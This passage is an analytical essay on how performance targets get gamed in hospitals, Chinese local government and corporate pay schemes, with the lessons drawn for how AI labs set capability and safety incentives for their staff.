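| Let patients see a family doctor within 48 hours | Refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead |

In the worst example, a large hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Both kinds of appointment needed the same specialists' time, so this was effort substitution of the kind that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

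Bevan and Hood couldn't say how common such behaviour was. Inspectors found signs of altered response times in a third of ambulance trusts. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found errors in the waiting figures at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, even though many came from the trusts themselves. Ministers had little reason to investigate further, since good figures suited them too.

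Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts reported that they had dealt with 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there's no obvious reason for them to misjudge it less each year. The eight-point rise in the survey figure therefore suggests that waits did fall, even if the official figure was too high.

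A fixed target also gives managers no reason to exceed it, and ambulance trusts tended to settle close to 75%. The department could have based each trust's next target on its last result, but then a good year would have led to a harder target. Soviet factory directors faced this problem, and Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105%, but never by 125%. A lab that raised each team's safety standard to match its previous year's result would give its teams the same reason to hold back.

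### England compared with Scotland

Waits in England might have fallen without the threat, for example because hospitals were getting more money. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced waits equally in both countries. By this comparison, the policy reduced the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 6 or 7 percentage points, according to OHE (2016).

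The comparison assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. OHE describes England as converging to the Scottish level, so England started with more long waits and might have partly caught up anyway. Bevan and Hood's figures, which count waits of over a year, put England far ahead of Scotland by 2003. The two sources measure different things, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

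Shorter waits, which the policy did not focus on, also fell relative to Scotland, according to the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*. Hospitals therefore didn't cut long waits merely by reordering the queue, since rushing through only the patients close to the limit would have made others wait longer.

A second paper, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010), addresses the problem of organisations with several objectives. OHE reports that quality, as measured by deaths and readmissions, did not suffer. This is good evidence against widespread harm of the most serious kind, but weaker evidence about harm that those two measures don't capture, such as a patient going blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment.

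### The four-hour target and deaths

From 2004 the government expected hospitals to deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours, and in 2010 it lowered the target to 95%. Critics predicted that hospitals would neglect other work or manipulate how waits were measured. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for both effects in data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. It found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and it found no evidence of either effect.

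This result is consistent with the examples that Bevan and Hood collected. An inspector can see patients waiting in ambulances outside one hospital on one evening, but Kelman and Friedman looked for patterns across the whole country. Their result makes it unlikely that these practices were common enough to do much measurable damage overall.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target saved lives. They used a method called bunching. Without the target, the number of patients leaving the department would change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next. With it, far more patients leave just before four hours than just after. They used the shape of the rest of the distribution to estimate how long these patients would otherwise have stayed.

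Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Deaths were 14% lower than they would have been without the target.

Bevan and Hood had listed a peak in departures at four hours as a sign of gaming. Either faster care or altered times could produce such a peak, and the records alone can't show which did. But altering recorded times would not reduce deaths, so the fall in deaths suggests that much of the change was real.

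The extra admissions are harder to interpret. Hospitals can meet the deadline by moving patients to a ward, so some patients may have taken up beds they didn't need. Others may have survived because they received more treatment. In an article on the economics site VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients and found that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. They concluded that shorter waits probably explained the improvement, but cautioned that this part of the analysis does not establish cause.

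If they are right, the target improved something it didn't measure, because waiting was dangerous. A capability target at an AI lab would need a similar connection to safety to improve it, and there is no obvious connection between a coding score and a rare failure. A target for how quickly staff investigate signs that a model is misbehaving is a closer match, since delay gives the model more time to do harm.

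### Stafford Hospital

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, had the same waiting-time targets as other hospitals. Between 2005 and 2009 its staff badly neglected patients' basic needs and left some lying in soiled sheets, according to Full Fact's *First, do no harm*. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into what had happened. Introducing the report of the second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, he said the system had "put corporate self interest and cost control ahead of patients and their safety".

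The hospital's managers wanted their organisation to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more financial independence. They cut staff to repair its finances. According to a summary by HFMA, a professional body for health service finance staff, the inquiry found no evidence that the trust or the regional health authority had considered how these cuts would affect safety. The inquiry also found that the application process dealt mainly with finance and governance. Monitor, the regulator that granted the status, learned of another regulator's concerns about the trust only after approving the application.

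In effect, foundation status had demanding financial conditions and weak safety conditions, so a trust could move towards it by employing fewer nurses. A lab would face a similar danger if it let a team release a model once the team had met its budget and schedule, and assumed the model was safe enough unless somebody objected.

Targets for access to care also played a part. According to The Independent's *The Francis report*, the hospital's leaders were obsessed with meeting the government's targets and denied the significance of high death rates and patients' complaints. Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013) records the government telling Parliament that managers had pursued a narrow set of targets to the exclusion of patient safety, but that Francis did not blame any specific policy.

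The case can't show how much the waiting-time targets, the cuts and poor leadership each contributed to the neglect. Other hospitals had the same targets and did not fail as badly, so the targets alone were not enough to cause neglect on this scale. They may still have been dangerous when combined with a shortage of nurses.

### How a good average can hide a disaster

Stafford's trust was presumably among the 155 that Kelman and Friedman studied, and its troubles overlapped with the last two years of their data. Their finding and Francis's can both be true. Suppose all 155 trusts are the same size, and a target lowers deaths by 2% at 154 of them but raises deaths by 40% at the other. Total deaths then fall by 1.7%. A researcher could correctly report this average even though patients at that one trust were in much greater danger.

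A bad hospital is also hard to identify from its death rate. If a hospital should expect 800 deaths a year, chance will often move the total up or down by about 28. Among 155 such hospitals, three or four would have at least 7% more deaths than expected in any year by chance alone. Managers who see a bad figure can therefore attribute it to chance, and many of them will be right. The Independent reported in 2010 that between 400 and 1,200 more people than expected had died at the Stafford trust over three years. Such estimates are very uncertain, as the width of that range shows, and they can't be used to tell how many of the deaths poor care caused.

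Hospitals also differ in how much a target harms their other work. One with spare nurses can speed up its emergency department and still look after the wards. One that has just cut its nursing staff has to take nurses from the wards, so the two tasks compete more strongly. In the two-task model, *k* would be higher at the second hospital, and an average over all hospitals would be a poor guide to it.

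Evidence that capability targets usually don't compromise safety would be less reassuring for frontier AI labs than for a hospital system, because the worst lab may matter more than the average one. A health ministry might accept a policy that helps 154 hospitals and harms one, if it can find that hospital and intervene. But a serious failure at one of the few frontier labs could harm people who have never used its products.

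The neglect at Stafford Hospital was exposed mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining, though attention to the death rates also helped. The hospital's overseers had not found the problem by watching the usual figures. Health authorities, local councillors and public involvement groups had detected no systemic failings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013).

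### Bonuses for medical groups and job centres

Bonuses in other public services have usually had smaller effects, both good and bad. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied groups of American doctors who worked with a large health insurer. They compared the change in quality of care after performance pay began with the change in a control group, for both rewarded and unrewarded kinds of care. They found neither a major improvement nor notable disruption.

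This is weak evidence that performance pay is harmless to unrewarded work. If the reward didn't lead doctors to do much more of the rewarded work, they had little reason to neglect the rest. The incentive may have been too weak to test whether the tasks compete. Similarly, a lab that added a small capability bonus and saw no fall in safety work would not have learned that a large bonus was safe.

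The British government tried team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, the agency that finds jobs for unemployed people and administers benefits. The scheme set targets for quantity and quality, but the agency measured quantity more precisely. In *Incentives in the Public Sector*, Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017) found that the scheme had no significant effect on average but a substantial positive effect in small teams. They also found that, where the scheme worked, it improved quantity more than quality.

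Team size matters because each person shares the reward with everyone else. If someone's extra work earns the team £100, that person receives £20 in a team of five but only £2 in a team of 50. Colleagues in a small team can also see who isn't trying. An earlier version of the study, Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2012), found that performance fell in large teams. Sharing the reward explains why people in large teams would ignore a bonus, but not why their performance would fall.

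Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2003) at first reported that quantity rose in the areas with bonuses, while quality did not improve. The later analysis no longer found an average gain, but quality responded little in every version of the analysis. Staff don't seem to have sacrificed it either. The government paid for both quantity and quality, but quality was measured less well, which made that part of the bonus less effective. A lab that adds a vague safety goal to the bonus of a large department would probably get a similarly weak response.

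Stronger rewards brought more of the problems that critics expect. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied programmes that moved from paying providers partly by results to paying them entirely by results. Providers engaged in "cream skimming", choosing the clients who were easiest to help. Among the more employable clients, more found jobs after the change, but the jobs didn't last any longer. The contracts rewarded placing someone in a job, so providers had little to gain from checking whether it was suitable.

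Koning and Heinrich also found that the cream skimming had little impact on results. Gaming is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't always do much damage to the goal the score is meant to measure.

### Choosing when to report results

In the United States, agencies that trained poor and unemployed people under the Job Training Partnership Act could earn awards for meeting yearly standards. One measure was the share of trainees who had jobs when they formally left the programme. Agencies had some freedom to decide when a trainee formally left, which was often after the training had ended.

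An agency can change its score without helping anyone find work by choosing when to record its unemployed trainees. Suppose the standard is a 60% employment rate. An agency with 58 employed trainees and 42 unemployed ones would miss it. If it keeps four of the unemployed trainees enrolled until the next year, its rate rises to 58 out of 96, or 60.4%, and it earns the award. An agency with 70 employed trainees and 30 unemployed ones has an incentive to do the opposite. It can record 16 more unemployed trainees this year and still meet the standard, which leaves fewer to record next year.

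Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether gaming a training programme's targets affected only the bookkeeping or also diverted time and other resources from useful work. They concluded that it harmed the programme's real goal.

A safety team could game a yearly limit on serious incidents in the same way. If it had already exceeded the limit in November, it could report every doubtful case immediately so that none counted toward the next year's limit. If it were just below the limit, it could keep investigations open until January. Managers could make this harder by dating each incident to the day the failure occurred, but they would then have to revise old scores when they discovered old failures.

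*A General Test of Gaming*, another paper by Courty and Marschke, proposes a way to detect hidden gaming. The test compares how well a measure predicts the real goal before and after people are rewarded for it. If the measure predicts the goal less well once rewards depend on it, gaming is the likely explanation. Their data from a public organisation fitted this pattern.

A lab could try this by running a new safety test for a year with no reward attached, then introducing the reward and comparing how well the scores predict failures after release in each period. The comparison would need many models. With only ten, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so even a large decline would be hard to detect. This method would work better for common failures in many small products than for disasters in a few large ones.

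### Shared processes and scarce appointments

The emergency departments and the eye clinic both had waiting-time targets, but the targets affected patients differently. Emergency patients all go through the same reception, tests and admission decisions, so speeding up any of these steps helps most of them, including those who would have waited far less than four hours anyway. At the eye clinic, giving an appointment to a new patient meant taking one from a returning patient, at least until the hospital hired more specialists.

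Even in emergency departments, managers could respond to the target either by improving the process or by cancelling operations and making ambulances wait. The fall in deaths suggests that the useful responses outweighed the harmful ones on average. It isn't clear why, but hospitals may have had so much avoidable delay that honest improvements were easy to make, much as teachers in Kenya and India had slack.

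Before setting a target, a lab could likewise ask how a team could most easily meet it. A team that has to run its capability tests sooner might automate the testing system, which other researchers could also use to look for failures. Or it might take over processors that a safety team had booked. The lab can discourage this by reserving those processors for the safety team in advance.

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because they thought the alternatives also had serious faults. They recommended auditing the data and making the details of monitoring less predictable, so that managers couldn't prepare for a known measurement on a known date. Unpredictable monitoring, like the secret weights that Ederer and colleagues analysed, makes it riskier for managers to concentrate on what they expect to count.

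Bevan and Hood also wanted inspectors to make random visits and talk to people face to face. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors nearly always get a useful tip from a member of staff. In the 1990s many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and its staff were distressed by what they saw. Bevan and Hood thought a visit might have revealed the problem where statistics alone did not. An outside evaluator at an AI lab could likewise learn a lot by asking researchers which checks they had skipped to meet a deadline.

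## Chinese officials judged on growth, deaths and pollution

For decades, Chinese local officials won promotion mainly by making their economies grow. From the early 2000s, the central government also judged them on accidental deaths and pollution. This is the closest public-sector case to an AI lab that has long promoted people for advancing capability and now also wants them to improve safety.

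The goals often conflicted. City leaders can raise growth by investing in infrastructure or granting tax breaks. They can reduce deaths and pollution by closing mines and factories, but this lowers growth. The new targets also applied to the people in charge, not just to specialist departments. In *Local Governance in China*, an employee of an environmental protection bureau says that the party secretary, the city's most powerful official, should be the one to swim in the river, not the head of the bureau. The equivalent in a lab would be a safety target for the chief executive.

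### Scored targets and veto targets

*Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of target for Chinese officials. Targets for growth and tax revenue are not binding, but more is always better, and promotion depends closely on the results. Since 2006, five-year plans have also included obligatory targets, which set a minimum standard for things such as emissions. Officials can lose their chance of promotion that year, or even their job, for missing an obligatory target, but they get no extra reward for beating it.

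These obligatory targets are also called veto targets because an official who misses one cannot be promoted, however fast the economy has grown.

Safety can also be one item in a weighted score. In 2009, social and workplace safety made up 10% of the leaders' total score in one city in Guangdong province, according to research that Shi and Xi (2018) cite in *Race to Safety*.

### Death ceilings

In 2004, each province received "death ceilings", which were limits on different categories of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would hold back officials' promotions. Some provinces also pressured city officials with "no safety, no promotion" rules.

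*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. Suppose a province expects 1,000 deaths in a year and its ceiling is also 1,000. If the deaths are independent, a total from 981 to 1,000 is about as likely as one from 1,001 to 1,020, at roughly 24% each. Better safety would make all high totals less common, but it wouldn't create a gap that begins at 1,001.

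Honest officials could produce some clustering below the ceiling by working harder when they were close to it and relaxing when they weren't. But they can hardly control accidents precisely enough to produce a sharp break. It is much easier to delay recording a death or to put it in another category.

Some of the improvement may have been real despite the break. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other, perhaps because city officials are closer to the mines, roads and factories where people die. In a lab, a safety target for the chief executive might similarly achieve little if team leaders are still promoted for benchmark scores.

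However, this comparison can't fully separate safer workplaces from hidden deaths. City officials with more to lose also have more reason to conceal a death, and provinces that adopted the rules may have cared more about safety anyway. A better check would use records that local officials don't control, such as insurance claims. Fisman and Wang have published their data, so other researchers can at least rerun the test at the ceiling.

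A lab that blocked a manager's promotion after three serious incidents would create a similar temptation. The manager would have little reason to hide the first incident but a strong reason to classify the third as minor.

### Competition over coal-mine deaths

Coal mining employed less than 4% of China's industrial workers in the early 2000s but caused more than 45% of industrial deaths. Shi and Xi studied quarterly deaths in 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. They found that a city tended to have fewer deaths when the other coal cities in its province had fewer. They found no such connection between nearby cities in different provinces.

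The provincial border matters because provincial governments compare their own cities when deciding promotions. If neighbouring cities become safer, a leader whose city stays the same looks worse. The connection became stronger after 2005, when the central government tightened its penalties for negligence. It also became stronger as the Communist Party's national congress approached, and was weaker for leaders born locally.

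Shi and Xi also tested whether officials hiding deaths could explain the pattern. Officials have more reason to hide deaths in the last quarter, when the yearly total is nearly complete, and distance from the provincial capital may affect how easily they can do it. Neither test suggested that concealment was the main explanation, though Shi and Xi accept that some may have occurred. This finding is compatible with the death-ceiling results, since officials may have reported most deaths honestly and altered the total only when it was close to a limit.

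Shi and Xi controlled for national changes and provincial trends, but a sudden provincial safety campaign could still make deaths fall in several cities at once. Their study is better evidence that officials cared how their safety record compared with their neighbours' than that competition saved lives, because leaders who only keep pace with their neighbours can also let safety slip together. A lab that ranked its teams on safety would face the same problem, since every team could do poorly without changing its rank.

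Safety also depended on who supervised the mines. Local governments legally owned most of the small township mines they were supposed to regulate. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates rose when control passed to lower levels of government, which they argue made it easier for regulators and firms to collude.

### Less sulphur dioxide and slower growth

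In late 2005, the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide emissions the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and party secretaries. In *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, Chen, Li and Lu (2018) compared how emissions and growth changed in cities that were more and less exposed to the policy. The new criterion significantly reduced both emissions and economic growth. Leaders in areas with stricter pollution rules gave up some growth to meet their targets.

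This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, because it covers both tasks. The factory trials showed that rewarding output can harm quality, but here a stronger incentive for the neglected goal reduced output. Cleaner air may have been worth more than the lost output, so the slower growth doesn't show that the policy was a mistake.

Official figures from this period may be unreliable. *Compliance, Efficiency, and Instrument Choice* (Stoerk, 2017) evaluated the 2006–2010 sulphur dioxide target with both official data and NASA satellite data, which initially gave different results. For growth figures, Nian found that counties manipulated their reports less after independent survey teams arrived. If officials exaggerated growth less once it mattered less for their careers, reported growth would fall even if output didn't.

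### Relaxing once the target is met

Many cities later had to reach a minimum number of days a year with acceptable air. Suppose the target is 250 days. A city with 199 acceptable days by the end of 11 November can't reach the target, because a non-leap year has only 50 days left. A city that records its 250th acceptable day on that date has already met the target, however dirty the air becomes afterwards.

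Cao and colleagues compared air quality shortly before and after such dates in 311 cities between 2015 and 2019. The air got worse as soon as a city had met its target early, and factories there emitted more sulphur dioxide. The effect was larger in cities whose growth had recently lagged behind others in their province, and was not statistically significant in cities that had been growing well. Leaders thus seem to have moved effort back to growth when they were under pressure to raise it.

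After failure became certain, however, the air improved. Officials could still protect their careers by reducing the shortfall, because superiors often tolerated a narrow miss, while a wide one nearly doubled the chance that the environment ministry would summon or publicly name a city's leaders. If the target had been strictly pass-or-fail, officials would have had no further reason to try.

A lab could similarly make the consequences of failing a safety test depend on how badly the model failed. That would give a team a reason to keep fixing a model that could not pass before the deadline.

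### Cleaner rivers above the monitoring station

A river monitoring station can detect pollution only from upstream. In 2003 the central government began using station readings to help decide promotions, which gave officials a reason to regulate factories just upstream more strictly than those just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) used this difference to measure what regulation cost.

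Guojun He and colleagues compared polluting factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 water-monitoring stations. Averaged over 2000–2007, the upstream factories were about 24% less productive, meaning that they produced less from the same labour, equipment and materials. Their emissions of chemical oxygen demand (COD), a general measure of organic water pollution, were between 52% and 57% lower. The comparison is convincing because the government had mostly chosen the sites for reasons such as the depth and speed of the water, before the readings affected anyone's career. Factories on either side of a station also had similar productivity from 2000 to 2002, before the gap appeared.

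The gap appeared mainly in cities whose leaders still had prospects of promotion, which suggests a link to officials' careers. It appeared only within about five kilometres upstream of a station, because pollution from further away mostly disperses before it gets there. Non-polluting industries had no such gap. A separate test found no sign that strict rules upstream had affected the results by helping factories downstream.

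The upstream factories had on average one extra wastewater treatment system and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Officials could also order them to shut down. He, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, describe an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government temporarily closed a list of polluting firms and tied their reopening to the readings at three monitoring stations.

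Guojun He and colleagues estimate that cutting COD emissions by 10% lowered productivity by about 3.4%, and that regulating industrial COD cost China more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007. The national figure is a rough extrapolation from factories near the stations, and it leaves out the benefits of cleaner water.

Regulating only the upstream factories probably made each unit of improvement more expensive. Suppose the cost of cleaning up equals the square of the reduction. Cutting pollution by 40 units at one factory then costs 1,600, while cutting it by 20 units at each of two factories costs 800.

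Officials also had little reason to reduce pollution that the targets didn't cover. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that the focus on COD gave officials weak incentives to cut other, more harmful pollutants. Firms can also exploit the timing of measurements. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes reports of firms releasing waste when it rains, and uses daily readings from 147 automated stations to investigate how common this is.

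The productivity gap was particularly large at automated stations, where readings are harder to falsify, so He and colleagues infer that officials had been manipulating readings at the manual ones. Automation seems to have replaced some cheating with real reductions in pollution, but only where the stations could detect them. A lab that makes a safety test harder to fake should likewise expect more real work on the failures the test covers, but not necessarily on others.

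### Winning over the monitors

City governments used to run the air-quality stations that their superiors relied on to judge them. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it selected and paid.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then gave other government contracts to the firms that monitored them. The chance that a city had awarded its monitor a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city awarded a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions against polluting firms near the stations. By a rough calculation, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement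 in the cities that awarded these contracts.

Satellite measurements are less precise than station measurements and could miss a small real improvement. But the pattern also fits officials' incentives, since the rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

The results also raise the question of whether Cao and colleagues' test could have missed some manipulation. They used station readings from an overlapping period to look for a suspicious jump at the limit for an acceptable day, and found none. But that test might not detect a trick that lowers all readings, such as spraying water. If a city stopped using such tricks once it had met its target, recorded air quality would worsen even if actual air quality stayed the same. A separate monitoring system recorded the rise in factory emissions, which makes it more likely that at least part of the change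 was real.

An AI lab could win over an outside evaluator in the same way, by offering it consulting work or other contracts, even if someone else paid for the safety evaluation. A ban on other business between the lab and the evaluator would help, although Fisman and colleagues speculate that such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

### How far a company resembles a Chinese city

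The Chinese evidence shows that people with strong incentives to raise output will respond to a strong second target, sometimes with a noticeable loss of output. However, they may focus much of their effort on what the monitor can detect. The results vary with the setting. In *Environmental Target and Government Performance in China*, Du and Yi report that earlier studies disagreed about whether environmental targets work. They see conflicting goals and unequal access to information as the main obstacles.

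The threat of losing a promotion is probably weaker in a lab. An ambitious Chinese official has few alternatives to a career in government, while a researcher who fails a safety gate may be able to join a rival. The central government can also impose targets on every city, but a lab can't impose its rules on competitors.

Officials can meet a pollution target by ordering factories to buy equipment or close. The officials lose some credit for growth, but the factory owners bear much of the expense. A research team that stops work on a benchmark to look for failures gives up its own time and results, so it may resist a safety target more than officials resisted pollution targets.

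Deaths and pollution are also common enough to count every year. Suppose a lab has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster each year and its managers lose their bonuses only if one happens. The managers will keep their bonuses in nine years out of ten without doing anything to reduce the danger. The lab would need a target for something more frequent, such as near misses.

The most important difference may be who controls the data. The central government could install its own sensors, and researchers could compare the readings with satellite data. A lab's head can similarly have a separate group test each team's work. But outsiders can't independently check most of what happens inside a lab, because the company holds the models, logs and incident reports. Without independent access to these records, a regulator that set a veto target for labs would depend on the companies' own figures,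 much as the central government once depended on cities to report their own air quality.

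## Statistical studies of safety goals in company pay

Many company boards now tie part of executives' bonuses to injuries, emissions or other non-financial results. Researchers can compare hundreds of companies with and without such goals, but the companies chose whether to adopt them. A company that adds an emissions target may already be planning to close its dirtiest plant. Emissions would then fall after the target appeared, even if executives ignored it.

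### When supervisors choose the weights

A company that writes several goals into a bonus plan may still reward mainly one of them. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied an international retail bank over several years. Its bonus plan used a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures, but let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. According to a summary by accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some measures, used factors that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria between periods. They gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones. Staff complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

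Ittner and colleagues found that supervisors did not give more weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results. They did give more weight to measures that had a target. Such supervisors would probably give little weight to a search for rare failures in an AI model, because it is hard to set a sensible target for the number of failures found when nobody knows how many there are.

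Data from one bank can't show how common this is. Discretion over pay worked well in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment in Munich, but the employers could see exactly how much effort workers put into each task.

In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall report that, among financial companies with similar strategies, those using a broader set of measures, especially non-financial ones, had higher stock returns. This doesn't show that the measures raised the returns, since well-run companies may both measure more and earn more.

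### Environmental and social goals

In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) read the pay disclosures of the large American companies in the S&P 500 for 2004 to 2013. The share that tied executive pay to a social or environmental goal rose from 12% to 37%. Using 4,533 yearly observations, they compared each company before and after it adopted such goals, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. They report that, after adoption, companies' market value relative to their assets rose by 3.1% and their toxic emissions fell by 8.7%.

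The size of the fall in emissions is less certain than its direction. Flammer and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus each company's toxicity-weighted emissions, so their estimate means a fall of about 8% for a company with emissions of 100 units, but 36% for a company with 0.3 units. Their averages imply that most observations were below one unit.

They also looked at whom the goals concerned. The table shows the estimated change in log emissions and in the number of strengths that an outside rating agency credited to the company, with p-values in brackets.

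| Whom the pay goal concerns | Emissions | Strengths: environment and communities | Strengths: employees and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and communities | −0.129 (0.003) | 0.226 (0.042) | 0.037 (0.742) |
| Employees and customers | −0.039 (0.254) | 0.023 (0.790) | 0.143 (0.195) |
| Nobody in particular | −0.030 (0.426) | 0.030 (0.796) | 0.032 (0.838) |

Vague goals seem to have had little effect. Goals for employees and customers, which presumably include most injury targets, had no statistically significant effect on either rating. But the estimate of 0.143 is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of environmental goals on environmental ratings.

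At companies that disclosed the amount, these goals determined an average of only 4.2% of executives' total pay. In the two-task model with *k* = 0.5, such a small reward would be too weak to offset strong financial rewards. Perhaps cutting emissions competed little with executives' other work, or the goals mattered because they drew attention to the problem. Companies may also have adopted the goals because they already planned to cut emissions.

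To address this last possibility, Flammer and colleagues used laws passed by Texas in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007 that explicitly allow directors to consider employees, communities and the environment. Companies incorporated in those states became about 14 percentage points more likely to adopt the pay goals, and estimates based on this increase were almost the same as the original ones. However, only two states changed their laws in these years, and the laws could have affected emissions directly, for example by allowing directors to approve a cleaner factory without changing anyone's bonus.

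*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020, comparing each company with itself over time. Adopting environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in general had no significant association with a company's direct carbon emissions, but adopting a goal specifically for carbon was associated with lower emissions. This suggests that specific goals work better than general ones, though a company is probably also more willing to name a specific target when it expects to meet it.

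Cohen and colleagues found no financial benefit. Stock returns were about 3 percentage points a year lower with ESG goals (95% confidence interval: about 7 points lower to no difference) and about 8 points lower with carbon goals. Cohen and colleagues may have looked too early, because Flammer and colleagues found that profits rose clearly only in the third year after adoption. But Flammer and colleagues also found that companies' market value rose within a year, so timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

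Executives' pay seems to have depended little on emissions. At companies with ESG goals, a 1% fall in emissions was associated with a rise of about 0.05% in executives' cash pay. By that estimate, an executive with $2 million in cash pay would gain about $10,000 from a 10% cut in emissions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may keep this link weak because the measures are noisy.

When companies adopted ESG goals, the weight on financial measures in pay tended to rise, while the weight on other non-financial measures fell. Many companies don't disclose their weights, so this result is tentative. If labs do the same, a lab that adds a security goal to its bonuses may take the weight from another safety goal rather than from capability.

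### Are the goals too easy?

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in 2022 that ESG goals are usually narrow and opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether they were hard to meet. Executives with influence over their boards could use easy goals to disguise excessive pay.

Cohen and colleagues found evidence against the idea that companies adopt ESG goals to raise executives' pay. Companies with these goals did not pay their chief executives unusually well for their size and industry, and they had more independent directors. But these findings don't show that the goals were demanding. Suppose a board moves 10% of a $1 million bonus from a profit target that executives meet half the time to a safety target that they always meet. This adds only $50,000 a year on average, which would be hard to detect in a pay package of several million dollars.

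### Injury bonuses and hidden injuries

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at a 2022 accounting conference, found fewer injuries at companies that tied executive pay to workplace safety. It found more injuries at companies where bonuses responded more strongly to performance. The two-task model predicts both results when safety and output compete for effort. But companies that already take safety seriously may be more likely to tie pay to it, which would produce the first result even if the safety incentives had no effect.

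*Incentivizing Safety*, in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, reports that tying executive pay to safety at energy companies had not yet measurably affected worker safety or environmental performance. It suggests tying a larger share of pay to safety and using long-term pay as well as annual bonuses, but says there is no firm evidence on what share would be enough.

Injury counts can also fall because people stop recording injuries. A federal jury in Tennessee convicted a construction firm's former safety manager of falsifying injury records at three nuclear power plants to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. *Show Me the Money!*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a mine where some workers hid injuries so that they and their colleagues would not be disqualified from a safety bonus. The bonus plan was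 found unlawful, and the case was under appeal at the time of writing.

Studies of safety bonuses are hard to interpret because workers may hide injuries. If workers covered by a bonus conceal one injury in ten, the recorded rate falls by 10% even though the workplace is no safer. Researchers can look separately at deaths and amputations, which are harder to hide, but these are so rare that a real improvement might not show up in the data.

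American regulators have tried to weaken the incentive to conceal injuries. SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* explains that a rule that took effect at the end of 2016 bars employers from discouraging injury reports. According to Fisher Phillips, regulators have also encouraged employers to reward people for reporting near misses and taking part in safety activities. Such rewards give staff a reason to report problems, but also to report trivial ones.

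### Injuries when companies just meet forecasts

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) tested whether financial targets harm safety, using injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Stock-market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors punish companies that fall short. A company that exactly meets or barely beats the forecast may have made a special effort to do so.

Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat the earnings forecast, according to Metroforensics (2017). The sample contained 35,350 yearly observations of workplaces at 868 companies. For a company that would normally have 400 injuries a year, that is 20 to 60 more.

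Companies in this position seem to spend less on safety and push staff harder to raise profit. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* reports that their injury rates were linked to higher output per employee and to discretionary spending. The link to spending is consistent with cuts to training and oversight.

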